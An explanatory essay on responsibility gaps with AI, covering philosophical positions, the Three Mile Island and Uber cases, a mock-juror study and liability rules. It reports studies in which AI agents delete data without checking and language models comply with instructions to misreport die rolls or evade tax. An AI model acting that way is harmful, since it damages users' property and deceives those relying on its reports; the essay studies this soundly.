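A court can make a manufacturer compensate an injured pedestrian, but she may also want to know why the car braked late, whether anyone deserves punishment for it, and who will stop it happening again. If people start to say that the car made the decision, they may stop looking for a person who owes her those answers.

### Four responsibility gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, separate problems that often share one name:

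- In a culpability gap, nobody is to blame for a harm because everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. An example is an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented.
- In a moral accountability gap, people can't explain their own actions to those affected. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic program may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis.
- In a public accountability gap, a public body can't explain or justify its actions to citizens.
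- In an active responsibility gap, the people who build or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the skill or motivation to fulfil it.

Public accountability can suffer even when the software has no discretion. A welfare officer who used to judge each case may now just pass on a program's result. The officer's discretion then moves to the programmers who turned the statute into software, and they often work for a private contractor. Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* (2018) describes contractors in some US states who could not or would not explain errors in their benefits systems.

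Matthias attributed the responsibility gap to learning machines, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and companies also produce culpability gaps, because many people each contribute a little to the result. A benefits office that uses only paper forms could lose track of who was responsible for a mistake. So a gap is not evidence that a machine decided anything.

*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) describes a European Commission report that adds a compensation gap, in which nobody has to pay for the harm. This is probably the easiest gap to close, since a legislature can name someone who must pay.

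### The desire to punish

Punishment is harder to reassign than payment. In an earlier paper, *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher argues roughly as follows.

1. When someone suffers a harm, people look for a culprit who deserves punishment.
2. Robots will cause more and more harms.
3. Robots don't deserve punishment, because they lack the necessary moral capacities.
4. Their makers and users often won't deserve it either, because the robots act too independently of them.
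5. People will therefore often want to punish someone when nobody deserves it.

Danaher supports the first step with experiments in which people punished rule-breakers even when doing so left them worse off, and matched the punishment to how blameworthy the person was. The fourth step depends on a high standard for deserving punishment: intent, recklessness or gross negligence. By that standard, nobody deserves punishment for many of the harms that involve no robots, such as those caused by a surgeon's momentary slip.

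Showing that a robot had decided to cause the harm would not close this gap, because the robot would also need to understand that it was doing wrong, and punishment would have to matter to it. Robert Sparrow, who raised the problem for autonomous weapons in 2007, thought such weapons might act for their own reasons, but that holding them responsible would make no sense because they couldn't suffer.

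### Is there really a gap?

Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. As Danaher summarises the argument, either we can trace responsibility for what a machine did to some person, in which case there is no gap, or we can't, in which case nobody is a fitting target for blame and the demand for one was mistaken. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that every harm must have a culprit. It is a weaker reply to Danaher's worry about punishment, because people may still want a culprit when there isn't one, and may settle for a scapegoat.

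*Find the Gap* agrees with Tigard that people routinely hold each other responsible despite incomplete knowledge and control, but objects that Tigard doesn't explain what justifies the practice. It justifies the practice on the grounds that holding people responsible helps make them more responsible. If we blame a driver for not checking her mirror, she and others may check next time. By the same reasoning, it could be worth holding a manufacturer responsible for a crash it couldn't have predicted, if that led to better testing. Reproaching the car would achieve nothing, though retraining its network might help.

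Other philosophers accept that there are gaps but don't find them troubling. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare AI to bridges, which occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what precautions are reasonable for a bridge, but people disagree about which are reasonable for AI.

Danaher goes further and welcomes some gaps in responsibility. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients will wrong one of them, or feel that she has, whatever she does. Handing such choices to a machine could spare people that burden, provided we accept that nobody is responsible for the outcome. But somebody has to write or approve the machine's rule for allocating ventilators, just as regulators and manufacturers had to decide how hard an airbag should inflate. It may be easier to choose a rule before anyone knows who the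 patients are, but the people choosing it can still choose badly.

Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, think much of this debate repeats older disputes about responsibility, especially about how much weight to give reactions such as resentment. That may be why learning more facts about machines rarely settles it.

### Machines that people supervise

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, argues that people are still responsible for what machines do even if the machines are agents. Even a simple robot that looks for objects of a certain shape and drops them in a bucket has a basic kind of agency. A self-driving car has a more advanced kind, because it pursues its goals within rules and under the authority of people who can stop it. But the car collaborates with the people who start, supervise and manage what it does, and they are responsible for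 its actions in roughly the way that a person in charge of others is responsible for theirs.

Google and Tesla responded differently to two crashes in 2016. In February, a Google test car hit a bus in Mountain View, California, and Google accepted "some responsibility". In May, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck that its sensors had missed, killing the man in the car. Tesla said that the customer was "always in control and responsible". Both companies promised to improve their systems. If the power to change how a car behaves is a form of control, Tesla had some control too, even if its customer was supposed to be in control of the car.

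Nyholm also holds that unpredictability alone is no excuse, and that a machine threatens human responsibility only if it is an autonomous agent in some significant sense. This would make it important to know whether machines decide, but it seems that even an autonomous agent need not threaten human responsibility. A tiger acts for itself, and nobody can fully predict or control it, yet a man who lets one loose in a park is responsible for what follows.

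In *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, de Jong (2019) gives a reply that is harder to answer, which is that many people are often involved without obviously collaborating. The passenger in a robotaxi, the engineer who trained its network and the contractor who drew its maps may never have heard of each other. Saying that people supervise the car then doesn't settle which of them should answer for it.

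### The nearest operator

When it isn't clear who should answer for a failure, the blame often falls on whoever was closest to it. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures and so protect the system, the way a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Two workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut itself down as designed. But a relief valve jammed open, so cooling water drained away, and backup water couldn't get through because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level.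 Its operators, misled by a tank that stayed full, thought there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

Newspapers blamed human error. The presidential commission criticised the plant's whole approach to safety, but it too blamed people, writing that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor. The operators did make it worse, but Elish points out that managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running, and that designers had built a control room that hid the information the operators needed.

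Without an independent measure of how much control the operator had, Elish's idea could be used to excuse anyone who works with a machine. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone and would probably have had time to react if she had been watching the road. They also found that the car had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but had not recognised her as a pedestrian, and that Uber had programmed it to wait one second before emergency manoeuvres, to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted automatic braking while its own system was driving.

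Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She deserved some blame because, unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, she could have seen what was happening. But the engineers had more time to consider their choice of a one-second delay than she had to brake.

### What jurors do with the AI's share

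Real juries can't assign fault to an AI system because it isn't a legal person, so their verdicts don't show how many jurors would like to. For *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, researchers asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors in two of four invented cases. In one, an AI agent deleted business data from a shared server whose manager had ignored two emails recommending backups. Participants divided 100 points of fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI itself.

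Of the 190 people who passed a comprehension check for both cases, 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one. One person gave it 65 points because it had deleted the data without checking with anyone. Another gave it 35 but said the AI could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it. The points people gave the AI were at most weakly related to how much self-control or feeling they attributed to the AI systems they use. So people may be able to blame a machine without thinking it has much of a mind.

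The researchers then told participants that the AI could bear no fault, and asked them to divide the points again. In the case of a leaked manuscript, three participants had each first given 10 points to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. They dealt with the AI's 15 points in different ways. Suppose the loss was $100,000 and the law reduces the victim's compensation by the victim's share of the fault.

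| What the juror did | New shares (victim, deployer, user) | The victim can recover | If the user has no money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave all 15 points to the deployer | 10, 55, 35 | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Spread them in proportion | 12, 47, 41 | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Gave more to the victim and the user | 25, 30, 45 | $75,000 | $30,000 |

The last column applies only if each defendant owes just its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim could collect the whole sum in the third column from the deployer if the user couldn't pay.

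Participants had given the AI some fault in 97 verdicts. In 71 of these (73%), at least part of the AI's share went to the victim, the user or both, beyond a small allowance for rounding. But this counts the juror who merely kept everyone's shares in proportion, which is also how American courts usually divide the share of a defendant who can't pay. If proportional spreading doesn't count, the victim or the user gained in 26 of 95 verdicts, or 27%. (Two had put all the fault on the AI, which left no proportions to keep.)

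Which figure is better depends on whether the deployer ought to answer for everything its AI does, and the researchers don't take a position on that. Even the 27% is uncertain, because some people may have changed their minds about the victim, and the experiment had no group that divided the points a second time with the AI still on the list to check for this.

The researchers suggest joint and several liability for those who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. This would protect victims when a user has no money, but it wouldn't help where the AI's share had gone to the victim alone, as it did in 23 of the 97 verdicts. They also checked whether jurors would bend their findings to suit liability rules. Participants who learned about a rule under which a small change in fault could greatly change who pays crossed the critical percentage in 10 of 258 verdicts, compared with 3 of 131 among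 those who learned about rules without such a jump.

### Asking a machine to cheat

People can also use a machine to distance themselves from a choice before any harm happens. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had people roll a die ten times in private and paid them one cent for each point they reported. Honest reports would earn 35 cents on average, and reporting a six every time would earn 60. Some participants reported their own rolls, while others had to delegate the reporting to a machine.

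| How participants reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By telling the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| By choosing data to train the machine | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The researchers think that vague instructions let people profit from cheating without having to spell it out. That doesn't explain the drop from 95% to 75%, which they hadn't expected, because someone who tells a machine to report a six whenever a two is rolled has spelled it out. Delegating the report may by itself make people less reluctant to cheat. The sums were tiny and there was no obvious victim, so people might hesitate more over a real fraud. The results were almost the same in a second study, in which participants could choose whether to delegate. About half delegated whichever method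 was offered, so there was no sign that people sought out the vaguer methods in order to cheat.

Someone who turned the dial to profit hadn't told the machine which numbers to report. But the machine already had the true rolls, so it could earn more only by misreporting them. Leaving the method to the machine doesn't seem to make that person less responsible than someone who typed in the false numbers. The case is different when there are many honest ways to reach a goal. A user who asks an AI agent to increase sales may have no reason to expect fraud, though he would have one if he also demanded that sales double by Friday.

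People may still blame users less for giving vague instructions. In the bank-hacking story, readers blamed the user far less for asking only for money than for ordering the theft. Carro and Lagnado also found that when the story included a developer, readers saw the user, but not the AI, as less of a cause of the theft. If these patterns hold outside experiments, people get less blame for giving the kind of instruction most likely to lead to cheating.

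Human assistants sometimes refuse to cheat. In a later study by Köbis and colleagues, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a person or a language model. They did not clearly ask the models to cheat more than they asked people to. But *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that when the instructions called for cheating as much as possible, 42% of the people and 93% of the models complied. In a similar experiment on tax evasion, the figures were 26% and 61%. The models, such as GPT-4, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The most effective safeguard that Köbis and colleagues tried on four models was an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, added to the end of the user's instructions. A company that deploys an AI agent can add such bans for wrongs it can foresee,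 so it can be at fault for leaving them out even if it never asked anyone to cheat.

### Six ways to allocate the cost

Lawmakers can choose who pays without first settling who is to blame. The table compares six rules.

| Rule | Who pays | What it deters | Does it matter whether the machine decided? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Whoever was careless | Carelessness by makers, deployers and users | No |
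| Strict producer liability | The producer of a defective product | Selling unsafe designs | No |
| Employer-style liability | The business that deployed the machine | Deploying unreliable systems, or replacing staff to avoid liability | Not if the law looks only at what the machine did |
| Colorado's relative-fault rule | Developers and deployers, according to fault | Carelessness by either | No |
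| Insurance fund | Everyone who pays the premium or tax | Little, unless riskier systems cost more | No |
| Legal personhood | The machine, from money set aside for it | Little, unless it must hold enough money | In some proposals |

Suppose a bookkeeping firm's AI agent deletes a client's records, and the client loses $100,000. Under negligence law, the client has to show that the firm or the developer failed to take reasonable care, for instance that the firm kept no backups. The harm must also have been reasonably foreseeable, which is harder to show if the agent learned its behaviour. If both took reasonable care, the client bears the loss.

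Strict liability would make the developer pay for harm caused by a defective agent, no matter how careful the developer had been. Justice Roger Traynor of California's Supreme Court defended strict liability in 1944, arguing that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among the public. The price of a product then reflects the harm it does, so people buy fewer dangerous ones. But a firm that expects the developer to pay for every loss has less reason to keep backups. The new EU directive adopts a version of strict liability, although it wouldn't cover records that the client kept for work.

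Under employer-style liability, the firm would pay as if a human bookkeeper had deleted the records. The AI's share of the fault would go to the deployer, so the victim would bear none of it. American courts already add shares together for human employees. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court treated the employer as 64% at fault, above the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability.

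An employer is normally liable only if the employee did something wrongful. To apply that rule to the AI, a court could ask whether a careful bookkeeper would have deleted the records, just as it could compare a self-driving car with a careful driver. It would not need to know whether the AI had decided to delete them.

The Colorado rule comes from a 2026 law that replaced the state's AI Act, and it covers discrimination. It applies when automated technology materially influenced an important decision about someone, and it divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. If a rejected job applicant loses $50,000, and a jury puts 70% of the fault on the developer and 30% on the employer, the developer's share is $35,000 and the employer's is $15,000. Because material influence is enough, a court need not ask whether the software made the decision.

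An insurance fund doesn't require anyone to be at fault. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin proposed a tax or compulsory insurance for all users of automated cars, since all users impose much the same risk and only luck determines whose car hurts somebody. If a million cars seriously injured 200 people a year, and each injury cost $2.5 million, every user would pay $500 a year. But if everyone pays the same, a manufacturer that halves the injuries its cars cause can't offer its customers a lower premium. Nyholm also expects that a tax or insurance wouldn't satisfy many people who want someone punished.

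Legal personhood is the only one of the six that people have tied directly to machine decisions. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would pay for the damage they cause, possibly including cases in which they make autonomous decisions. By 2020 the Parliament had concluded that AI systems didn't need legal personality. List has suggested treating some AI systems like group agents, such as companies, which can be responsible in their own right. That suggestion depends on what the machine can do, but legal personhood itself doesn't, because the law can grant it to anything, including a company with no staff.

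However, a victim gains little by suing a legal person with no money. In 1966 New York's highest court heard a claim by a pedestrian badly injured by a taxi. The taxi's owner had divided his business into ten companies, each with two cabs and only the minimum insurance of $10,000. The court held that this arrangement was not enough, by itself, to make the owner personally liable. If each robotaxi were a legal person, an operator could divide its business in the same way, with each car taking the place of a company.
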